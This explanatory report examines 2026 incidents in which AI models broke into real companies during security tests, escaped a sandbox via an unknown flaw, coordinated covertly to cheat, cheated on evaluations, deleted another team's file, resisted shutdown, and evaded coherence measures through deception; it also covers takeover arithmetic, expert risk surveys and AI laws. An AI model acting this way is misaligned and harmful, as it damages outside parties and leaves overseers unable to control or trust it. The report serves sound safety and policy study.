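According to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's system after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Gizmodo reported that the target, the model's purpose and the extent of the damage were not yet known.

Google's Gemini models broke into three companies' systems in May during a cybersecurity test. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reports that the test's fictional company shared its name with a real one, and that the models stopped as soon as they realised they had reached real companies. In *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Kerns (2026) adds that the models reportedly took no information.

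Irregular told Sabin that the same security problems lay behind the Gemini incident and those involving other companies' models. In this common-cause failure, problems at one supplier exposed outsiders to models from at least three developers. But Gemini stopped when it recognised a real company, while Opus 4.7 carried on. The exercises were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the open connection did not determine how far a model would go.

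In OpenAI's best-known case, the models gained access through their own abilities rather than through a connection someone had left open. They escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that they were trying to cheat on a security test and had earlier used an internal message board to help one another without OpenAI's knowledge.

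### What if only one thing had gone wrong?

If the internet had been open but the models had been careful, there would probably have been little or no harm. In its first search, Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. This rate is weak evidence of how careful the models were, because in many of the other runs the model may have had no reason to look outside the exercise.

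The replays are more informative because they change only the model, not the situation. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its software, it held back in about 23 per cent of replays, the newer Mythos 5.1 in about 85 per cent, and Opus 5 in all of them. But in the research model's situation, Opus 5 almost never held back. Because a model that holds back in one situation may not do so in another, even a much better model would not have made the open connection safe.

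Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environment had been sealed, even if the models had been just as reckless. Mythos 5 would have attacked simulated companies, and nobody outside would have noticed. When Anthropic later built simulated exercises of this kind, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary tests, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the surroundings really were fake.

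Sealing the environment doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. A reckless model must be exposed to outside systems to do harm, but that exposure can be deliberate. As OpenAI's case shows, a capable enough model may also escape an environment that people believe is sealed.

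The two explanations therefore combine. If a test has a 1 per cent chance of an open connection, and a model has a 10 per cent chance of misusing one, the chance of a break-in is 0.1 per cent. Removing either cause reduces that chance to zero, so the blame can't be divided between them. Closing the connection is likely to be the shorter-lived remedy, because it works only against models that cannot reopen it, and more models will be able to as they improve. It is also no use for the many jobs that need internet access. Public versions of Claude have additional safeguards, and Anthropic found that those on one version would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

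### A drive to continue, or conflicting instructions?

In laboratory tests, some models have hindered attempts to shut them down. One interpretation is that they have a drive to continue, which the theory of instrumental convergence predicts for systems with almost any goal. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 for a simpler explanation, that conflicting instructions confused the models. When a model is instructed both to finish its work and to allow a shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority.

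If a model resists shutdown because it is confused about its instructions, a clear statement that shutdown comes first should end the behaviour. If it resists because it has a strong drive to continue, the behaviour should persist despite that statement, or at least reappear when the model has another way to continue.

Some evidence from the Claude incidents bears on the dispute, although they were not shutdown tests. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times and continued because the command for giving up was broken. This is hard to reconcile with a general drive to keep going. In replays, Anthropic offered the research model a clear way to end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model always took it within four turns of losing its target.

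Confusion does not explain everything Mythos 5 did. When Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the next action, it stopped in only 40 per cent, though the instruction was equally clear. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model's recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. Such momentum would be a tendency to continue the current task rather than a wish to survive, but it could still make a system harder to stop.

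### Do more capable models misbehave more?

Recent tests do not show a simple relationship between capability and misbehaviour. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

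OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated in only 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, and its newer Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so how a company trains its models may matter more than how capable they are. A low cheating rate could also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests.

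AISI's results from July reflect less well on the leading companies. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability tests. In the security tests, the rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子's (2026) Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated slightly more often than the older GPT-5.5. AISI, too, thought the rates depended heavily on training methods and not just on capability.

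Anthropic's experiments support this. The company gave one version of Claude Opus 4.8 extra training that encouraged cheating, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. That version carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight publicly used or recently released Claude models that Anthropic tested did so. Anthropic also regrets leaving out of Mythos 5's training some exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. The company had feared these exercises made the model lazy, but now thinks leaving them out probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour.

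Telling a model not to cheat also helps, but not reliably. In tests of 22 models (Kouremetis 2026, *Every Model Cheats*), the strictest instructions reduced the rate of cheating on security tasks from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more after being warned. A warning would have no effect on a coding error like the Therac-25's, so this behaviour is not much like an ordinary bug. But a model that pursued a goal above everything else would not usually be deterred so easily either.

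MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) argues that many of the year's cases look deliberate and premeditated, since the models often write out a justification for what they are doing. This is good evidence that the behaviour is not accidental, but it does not show that the models have goals beyond getting a high score or finishing the task. The most common complaint from users also points to excessive zeal. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* classifies 43.4 per cent of 3,607 reports as "overeagerness", though the reports are unverified posts and come only from people with complaints.

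As with ordinary faults, a lower rate of cheating may not reduce harm if people trust the better model with more important work. More capable models can also do more when they misbehave, so they may cause more harm even if they misbehave no more often.

### Teams in which nobody is responsible

Agents that are careful individually can also be careless as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less per patient.

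No program could meet both the limit on missed cases and the limit on cost, so the agents had to choose which to break. Of the 100 patients in the test data, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the lowest possible average cost was (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, but only about 1 to 5 points with the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Here too, capability was a poor predictor of safety, and a model's results on one task did not predict its results on the other.

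Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Psychologists have studied this in bystanders at emergencies since the 1960s. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program and were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it if they did notice. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers allowed for those three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This explanation worked less well for the news task.

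Having the agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program. High-reliability organisations similarly let the person who best understands an emergency take charge. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks designed to force a conflict between safety and other aims, so the gaps in ordinary use may be smaller.

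The problem was largely in how people had divided the work, so it was a design error in a system built from highly capable parts. It didn't require a harmful goal in any of these agents or a misplaced minus sign in the code. If hospitals used such a program without checking it, the missed cases could lead to more than 50 deaths, even though each agent had done the job it was given.

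## Do errors become more random or more consistent as models improve?

A reckless agent doesn't necessarily make the same mistake every time. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 usually published its harmful software but sometimes held back. The failures of very capable systems may look like accidents if errors become more random as models improve, or more like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal if errors become more consistent.

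### The hot mess theory

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that errors would become more random as models improve. He proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherently it tends to behave. Humans, for example, seem to be the cleverest animals on Earth, yet they change their minds, sabotage their own plans and want incompatible things. His view contrasts with the usual fear about superintelligence, which is that it would relentlessly pursue a mistaken goal.

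To test this, he recruited 14 acquaintances with research training, mostly in neuroscience and machine learning. Some listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and organisations. Five others ranked these by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well each one's behaviour fits a single fixed aim. Among living things, organisations and AI models, the raters judged the more intelligent ones to be less coherent.

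The rankings are opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and pointed out that a crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand less of what a crow is doing.

He also conceded that a less coherent agent could still be more effective. An early reply to the post observed that humans are much less coherent than amoebas but kill vast numbers of them whenever they use bleach. An agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies consistently. With invented numbers, an agent with an ability of 10 that applies 80 per cent of it scores 8, while one with an ability of 100 that applies 40 per cent scores 40. Growing incoherence is therefore reassuring only if it reduces that share faster than ability grows.

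### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team, which did the work through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They used a standard statistical formula:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one, and *variance* measures how far its answers scatter around their own average. Hägele and colleagues then defined *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance:

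error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose the right answer is always 0 and the error is the average squared distance from it.

| System's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 or −3, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 or 5, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

The first two systems are equally inaccurate, but the first always errs in the same direction and the second errs in no consistent direction. The third errs in one direction on average, but its errors vary.

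Many ordinary faults, such as those in MCAS and the CrowdStrike update, cause consistent errors, so bias can come from bugs as well as from misaligned goals. A low share of variance is therefore only weak evidence of a steady wrong goal, though a high share is some evidence against one.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. All are *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers a wide range of academic subjects. They also fixed bugs in real software and answered safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

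The team collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they repeated each question and also varied the worked examples before it. Letter answers can't be averaged, so they used a version of the formula that compares the probabilities a model gives to each option. For the software repairs, they ran all 500 tasks 30 times and recorded which automatic checks each repair passed.

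The most consistent finding was that errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. This held for every model and every kind of task. In an extreme case the team selected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers almost every time the team asked it the same question about being disconnected.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest group of questions, the larger models made fewer errors, but a greater share of their error came from variance. That share also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models on the hardest MMLU questions, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

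In a more controlled experiment, the team trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned where the bottom was sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

If a model's errors are independent, averaging *E* of its answers divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged. For example, a system with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9 has an error of 10. Averaging nine of its answers cuts the variance to 1 and the error to 2, which lowers the error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the pattern with o4-mini, using groups of up to 32 answers. The method is less useful for agents, because actions such as deleting a database can't be averaged.

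### A share of error, not an amount

A model can score high on error-incoherence while making very few errors. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, imagined a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Almost all of its error comes from variance, so it scores high, but it would be strange to call such a reliable model a mess. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent.

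The problem is easiest to see when a model has only two choices. If a harmful action counts as 1 and restraint, the right choice, counts as 0, a model that takes the harmful action with probability *p* has an error of *p*, a squared bias of *p*² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Its error-incoherence is therefore 1 − *p*, which is how often it chooses restraint.

In the replays from the publishing decision, Mythos 5 went ahead 77 per cent of the time, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.23. The newer Mythos 5.1 went ahead about 15 per cent of the time, which gives 0.85. By this measure, the more careful model is far more "incoherent". On a single yes-or-no decision, any improvement that doesn't eliminate the error raises error-incoherence.

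Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found much the same problem in the multiple-choice results. When a model's answers are single letters, its error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from its most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores 1, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores 0.125.

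A made-up example with 100 questions shows how this can produce a trend with model size. Suppose the smaller model gives the same wrong answer every time to each of 40 questions, while the larger model does so for only 5. Each model usually answers its remaining questions correctly but sometimes makes mistakes.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong in the same way | 40 | 5 |
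| Questions it usually gets right | 60 | 95 |
| Rate of slips on those questions | 20 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Slips per 100 answers | 12 | 9.5 |
| Wrong answers per 100 | 52 | 14.5 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.23 | 0.66 |

The larger model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds and contradicts itself less often, but its error-incoherence almost triples because most of its consistent mistakes have disappeared.

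Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original multiple-choice data with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, both on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions and on GPQA.

These results are consistent with the original calculation. Slips do make up a greater share of the larger model's mistakes in the table, which is useful to know when deciding how to prevent the mistakes it still makes. But larger models behave less erratically on these questions, so the original data don't show that models become more erratic as they get larger.

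### Does thinking longer cause the scatter?

The effect of longer reasoning is harder to dismiss. Error-incoherence rose on the questions that took models longest, even though models were less accurate on those questions and lower accuracy by itself would usually reduce incoherence. An obvious explanation is that hard questions make models both reason longer and guess more.

Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing each model's attempts at the same question. They split the attempts into those that took more time than the model's median for that question and those that took less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence.

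This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but other explanations remain. A short argument may lead to only one or two of the options, while a longer one can plausibly lead to any of them. Confusion may also cause a model to reason for longer.

Another of the team's results supports that last possibility. When they deliberately gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning directly caused the incoherence, a larger budget should have increased it. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a symptom of trouble, which would still make it a helpful warning sign for the model's supervisors.

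### Inability, deception and the reply to critics

A system can miss its target consistently because it has the wrong aim or because it lacks the ability to do better. RobertM argues that *The Hot Mess of AI* confuses the two, particularly in the experiment with the bowl-shaped surface. The smallest models stopped in the wrong place because they could not follow the route, not because they had a different aim. The fall in bias as models grew shows that larger models were better at the task, but it is poor evidence about whether a very capable system would have good aims.

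RobertM also objects that the approach more or less assumes away deceptive systems. One of the researchers replied that a deceptive system would show up as bias, since it would consistently produce an outcome that people did not want. But that is true only when the system acts on its real aim. If it behaved well whenever it suspected a test, apart from a few careless slips, every recorded error would count as variance, and the measurements would look reassuring until the system was in a position to do what it wanted.

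Even an accurate record can obscure a serious bias if it averages over too many harmless tasks. A system might do the right thing in 999,999 cases out of a million and reliably do something disastrous in the remaining one. Its average bias would be tiny, although that one case could matter more than all the others together.

In a comment under RobertM's post, one of the researchers accepted some of the criticism. The researcher wrote that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The experiments did not measure other kinds of coherence, such as whether a model's mistakes within a single long task are related. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

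A revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" where the abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR still uses "incoherence". Hägele and colleagues also revised their blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The post still presents the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained the system to pursue. In its example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

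The revised claim is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. The tasks had clear right answers, which the formula requires. Nobody has a comparable list of right answers for running a company or a power station over several months, where a hidden goal would matter most.

### What newer models do

Hägele and colleagues ran their tests in the summer of 2025, before any of the Mythos models existed, so the reasoning models in the original study were already old by late 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the full study on the strongest current systems, but two newer projects test parts of it.

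Graham and colleagues put the same 175 questions, 20 times each, to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. They chose questions that were short, clear and either important or easy to answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Another model then sorted each set of 20 answers into positions that one person could not sincerely hold at the same time.

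They avoided vaguer questions because even a perfectly coherent model can give different answers when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference. In an earlier experiment they cite, models had to choose between people from different countries. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, so some of the apparent inconsistency may have come from making a model choose when it had no preference.

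The 16 models rarely contradicted themselves. On average, their answers varied about as much as 1.06 equally common positions per question would, where 1 is perfect agreement. Depending on the model, all 20 answers agreed on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. Twenty answers would often miss a rare contradiction, though. A model that contradicts itself once in 100 answers has only an 18 per cent chance of doing so in 20.

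GPT-4.1 models given extra training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour did much worse. The version trained to write insecure code held the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. When asked about unintended goals, it said in one answer that it wanted power and in another that it wanted to make the world better.

This result weakens the case that such models have acquired a stable harmful goal. It also casts doubt on using them as stand-ins for the consistently misaligned systems that worry safety researchers. Lost ability may explain part of the inconsistency, since the insecure-code model's score on a school mathematics test fell from 94 to 78 per cent. But other narrowly trained models contradicted themselves without losing any mathematical ability. Mixing harmless examples into the training restored consistency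 in two models trained on politically slanted economics.

Short conversations may make the newest models look more consistent than they are, because Hägele and colleagues found the most scatter in long tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks for agents, which have to complete many steps. It measured the models' consistency, resistance to disturbances and ability to predict their own failures. Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new releases, while accuracy rose much more.

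They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Improving from 50 to 90 per cent success therefore raises the score from 0 to 0.64, but improving from 0 to 50 per cent lowers it from 1 to 0, because the agent no longer fails predictably. A model may thus become less consistent on a hard task before mastering it.

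The two projects' findings are compatible if current models answer simple questions consistently but remain erratic over long tasks. Neither project shows whether a model's errors in long tasks have a common direction. Evidence about models' preferences is also mixed. Graham and colleagues describe one study in which larger models made choices that better fit a consistent set of preferences, and another in which models at every level of ability often failed to prefer an improved version of an option they had already chosen.

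### When training rewards the wrong thing

Hägele and colleagues raise the most important caveat themselves. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. They believed the second gap was negligible in their experiments because the training target and the right answer were the same.

Now suppose people want an answer of 0, but the training mistakenly rewards an answer of 3. A weak model might average 5 with a variance of 16, which gives an error of 25 + 16 = 41 and an error-incoherence of 0.39. A stronger model that has learned its training target almost perfectly might average 3.1 with a variance of 0.5, which gives an error of 10.1 and an error-incoherence of 0.05. Better training has removed most of the scatter, but the stronger model consistently answers about 3 instead of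 0.

Hägele and colleagues worry that such errors will come to dominate wherever the training objective is poor, because other sources of error shrink as models improve. The copied summaries that GPT-2 produced in 2019 were an early example. The team advises worrying relatively more about badly chosen objectives and models that exploit a task's scoring, and less about a perfect optimiser with a goal that nobody trained for.

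That is sensible advice, although it doesn't depend on the disputed finding about size. The widespread cheating in 2026 is enough to show that models often learn to satisfy a score without serving its purpose. It also means that the most hopeful interpretation of the hot mess theory depends on a training objective that matches what developers want, which they have not achieved.

### Are inconsistent errors less dangerous?

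A single wrong action can cause a large disaster, so inconsistent errors are still dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues note that engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat variation as a danger in itself and require critical software to respond the same way every time. A pilot can correct for an altimeter that always reads 10 feet too high, but not for one whose error changes from flight to flight.

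Sohl-Dickstein argues that incoherence is less likely to surprise people because it will be obvious at every stage of development. That holds for frequent errors but not for rare ones. If a model makes a dangerous mistake at random in one run out of 10,000, a developer who tests it 1,000 times has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing the mistake, but it would happen about 100 times in a million uses. A mistake that always occurs in a particular situation is easier to find, if someone thinks to test that situation.

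Random errors are less likely than a shared bias to cause a common-cause failure if each copy of a model makes them independently. But Hägele and colleagues cite research that found larger models tend to make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. Errors that look random across one model's repeated answers can also be common to many models if the same situations are difficult for all of them.

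Inconsistency matters most for existential catastrophe, because a takeover would probably require a long series of successful actions against people trying to stop it. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time has a 0.6 per cent chance of completing the plan. At 99 per cent per step, the chance is 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 90 per cent. A system that can notice and fix its mistakes needs less reliability at each step.

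This calculation depends on how often a system slips, not on what share of its errors are slips. Companies have strong reasons to reduce slips because customers want agents that can finish long tasks. RobertM similarly points to the effort AI companies put into systems that can solve very difficult problems over long periods. One of the researchers answered that companies are trying to reduce errors overall, not to make the remaining errors more consistent. That is correct, but an agent reliable enough to complete a hundred-step task for a customer could also complete a hundred-step plan that nobody wanted, if it ever adopted one.

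## How do experts and laws weigh the two kinds of failure?

No experiment can measure how likely an AI system is to cause a mass catastrophe in the next few years. Governments still have to decide which systems to regulate, and companies have to decide which precautions to pay for, so both depend heavily on expert judgement.

### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for the Delphi study that supplied the threshold for a mass catastrophe. The study ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts finished all three.

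For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody took new precautions against AI risks, then assuming that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Three of the 24 risks directly concern bugs and misaligned goals.

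| Risk | Chance of mass catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Between 5% and about 18% | Between 5% and 10% |

The ranges in the last row follow from the study's other results. With precautions, all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent, and lack of robustness was not among the five that stayed above 10. It was also not among the risks that fell most, each of which fell by at least 8 points.

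With precautions, the experts put misalignment and lack of robustness within about four percentage points of each other. The gap is small given that the study's 95 per cent confidence interval for dangerous capabilities was 16.9 to 26.4 per cent. At least for mass catastrophes, these experts did not treat unreliable AI as a trivial risk compared with AI that has the wrong goals. The study does not estimate existential catastrophes separately.

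The effect of the precautions is harder to judge. Saeri and colleagues described them only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. Risks with higher initial estimates also had more room to drop.

### The experts' reasons

One expert who worried about misaligned goals expected that by 2030 models would finish tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought this would be enough for a sustained cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Another thought a single superintelligence was less likely than many narrow systems, each maximising profit or managing a power grid. This expert expected the systems' smaller misalignments to cause economic and social damage. Others doubted that current AI systems have goals at all.

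On robustness, one expert thought a catastrophe was possible if critical infrastructure or defence systems relied on fragile AI components and had no fallback. The same expert expected stress tests, fail-safe design and human oversight to make most failures much less harmful. Another expert feared that companies rushing to release models would ignore rare conditions, especially in finance.

The argument that people can correct failures may not always hold for systems of many interacting agents. One expert imagined millions of agents producing behaviour that nobody intended, while people depended on them too much to "just turn it off". A harmful process could then continue even if no agent resisted shutdown, because stopping it would do too much damage. For example, hospitals that had closed their manual systems might have to keep using a faulty AI system while engineers looked for the error.

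### Why the categories overlap

The study's definition of dangerous capabilities covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons development. It includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and "failure in the AI system". The 21.5 per cent therefore includes some ordinary faults in powerful systems and a great deal of deliberate misuse, as well as the danger from misaligned goals. One expert counted deaths from AI-enhanced drones in the war in Ukraine as harm from dangerous capabilities.

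The other two categories, misalignment and robustness, also overlap. An expert writing about misalignment gave the example of a coding agent that deletes a live database, and imagined the same thing happening to the FAA's records. An expert writing about robustness blamed most current failures on brittle behaviour and misgeneralization, and included flattery as an example. But the study's definitions place goal misgeneralization under misalignment, so two experts could picture the same accident and count it under different risks.

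Another expert, writing about AI systems that nobody can interpret, attributed the Boeing crashes to AI. But MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the crashes, only followed a fixed rule, so some of the experts' worry about AI is evidently worry about software in general.

### Why the percentages cannot be added

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a mass catastrophe if no new precautions are taken. These chances cannot be added to get an overall probability, because a single event could belong to several categories. For example, a race between companies might lead one of them to release an unsafe model with dangerous capabilities, which then attacks a power grid.

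Treating the risks as independent doesn't work either. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent each would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18), but the true figure could be far lower if the same few events accounted for most of the risks. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring a high one from their results.

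The figures for different risks also come from different groups of experts, so a difference between two risks may partly reflect who rated them. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 125 for misalignment and 127 for lack of robustness.

### Beliefs, not frequencies

The submarine losses mentioned earlier are a frequency, because the Navy could count the years and the wrecks. Nobody can count the five-year periods in which advanced AI did or did not cause a mass catastrophe, so the 21.5 per cent is an average of what experts believe. An average can hide wide disagreement. If 80 out of 100 experts put the chance at 5 per cent and the other 20 put it at 85 per cent, the average would be 21 per cent, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe.

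The study's scale also covers harms other than deaths and financial losses. Its examples of catastrophic harm include an infrastructure collapse that leaves "multiple countries without power". Parts of two countries lost power in 2003, and few people would consider that blackout comparable to a million deaths. A fault could reach the top of the study's scale much more easily than it could kill a million people.

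Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with accurate records do, and people worried about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its risks. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but they used a threshold of 800 million deaths. Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, described the results as things "that experts think are worth paying attention to now" (Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*).

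The numbers don't support a much stronger conclusion than that. They are also a year old, and the experts finished before the break-ins of 2026, which might have raised their estimates for misalignment, faulty safeguards or both.

### Laws based on use and laws based on capability

When legislators decide which systems a law covers, they tend to follow one view of the danger or the other. Laws based on use focus on exposure and cover systems according to the job they do, while laws based on capability cover models according to how powerful they are, whatever their job. The European Union's AI Act uses both approaches, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are based on capability.

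The AI Act's list of *high-risk* uses includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Companies that make such systems must manage the risks, test the systems for accuracy and robustness, keep records of what the systems do, and design them so that people can oversee and stop them. The Act suggests backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Most of these measures reflect lessons familiar to engineers from the Therac-25.

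These duties do not apply yet. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2027, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

The other part of the Act covers *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks the models pose to society, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. An accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

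SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to SB 53, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

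| Law | What triggers it | Date | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses | The system's job | 2027, after a postponement | Software that doesn't count as AI |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Capability, presumed above 10^25 operations | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Weaker models in important jobs |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | January 2026 | Weaker models, and most ordinary faults |
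| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Due in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |

### What the laws leave out

Neither part of the AI Act would have covered most of the software disasters described earlier. The Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so MCAS, Robodebt's averaging rule and the hypothetical grid program would fall outside it. It also doesn't count components used only for cybersecurity as safety components, which leaves out products like CrowdStrike's.

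Other laws cover some of the ordinary faults that AI laws leave out. Regulators certify aircraft and medical devices whether or not they contain AI, and the United States made reliability standards for the power grid compulsory after the 2003 blackout. Such rules can fail, as the 737 MAX shows.

The American laws have a different gap. SB 53 would not apply to a model trained with a tenth of the law's computing threshold, even if the model controlled a city's water supply and malfunctioned badly. Even for the largest models, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate provision covers some models that deceive their developers. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so most of them probably would not have qualified.

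Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. But it is only a rough guide to capability, and it doesn't measure exposure. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every year. If a model takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026, an equally capable one would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2029 and would no longer meet California's threshold. The European Commission can add models below its own threshold if they are capable enough, which partly solves this problem.

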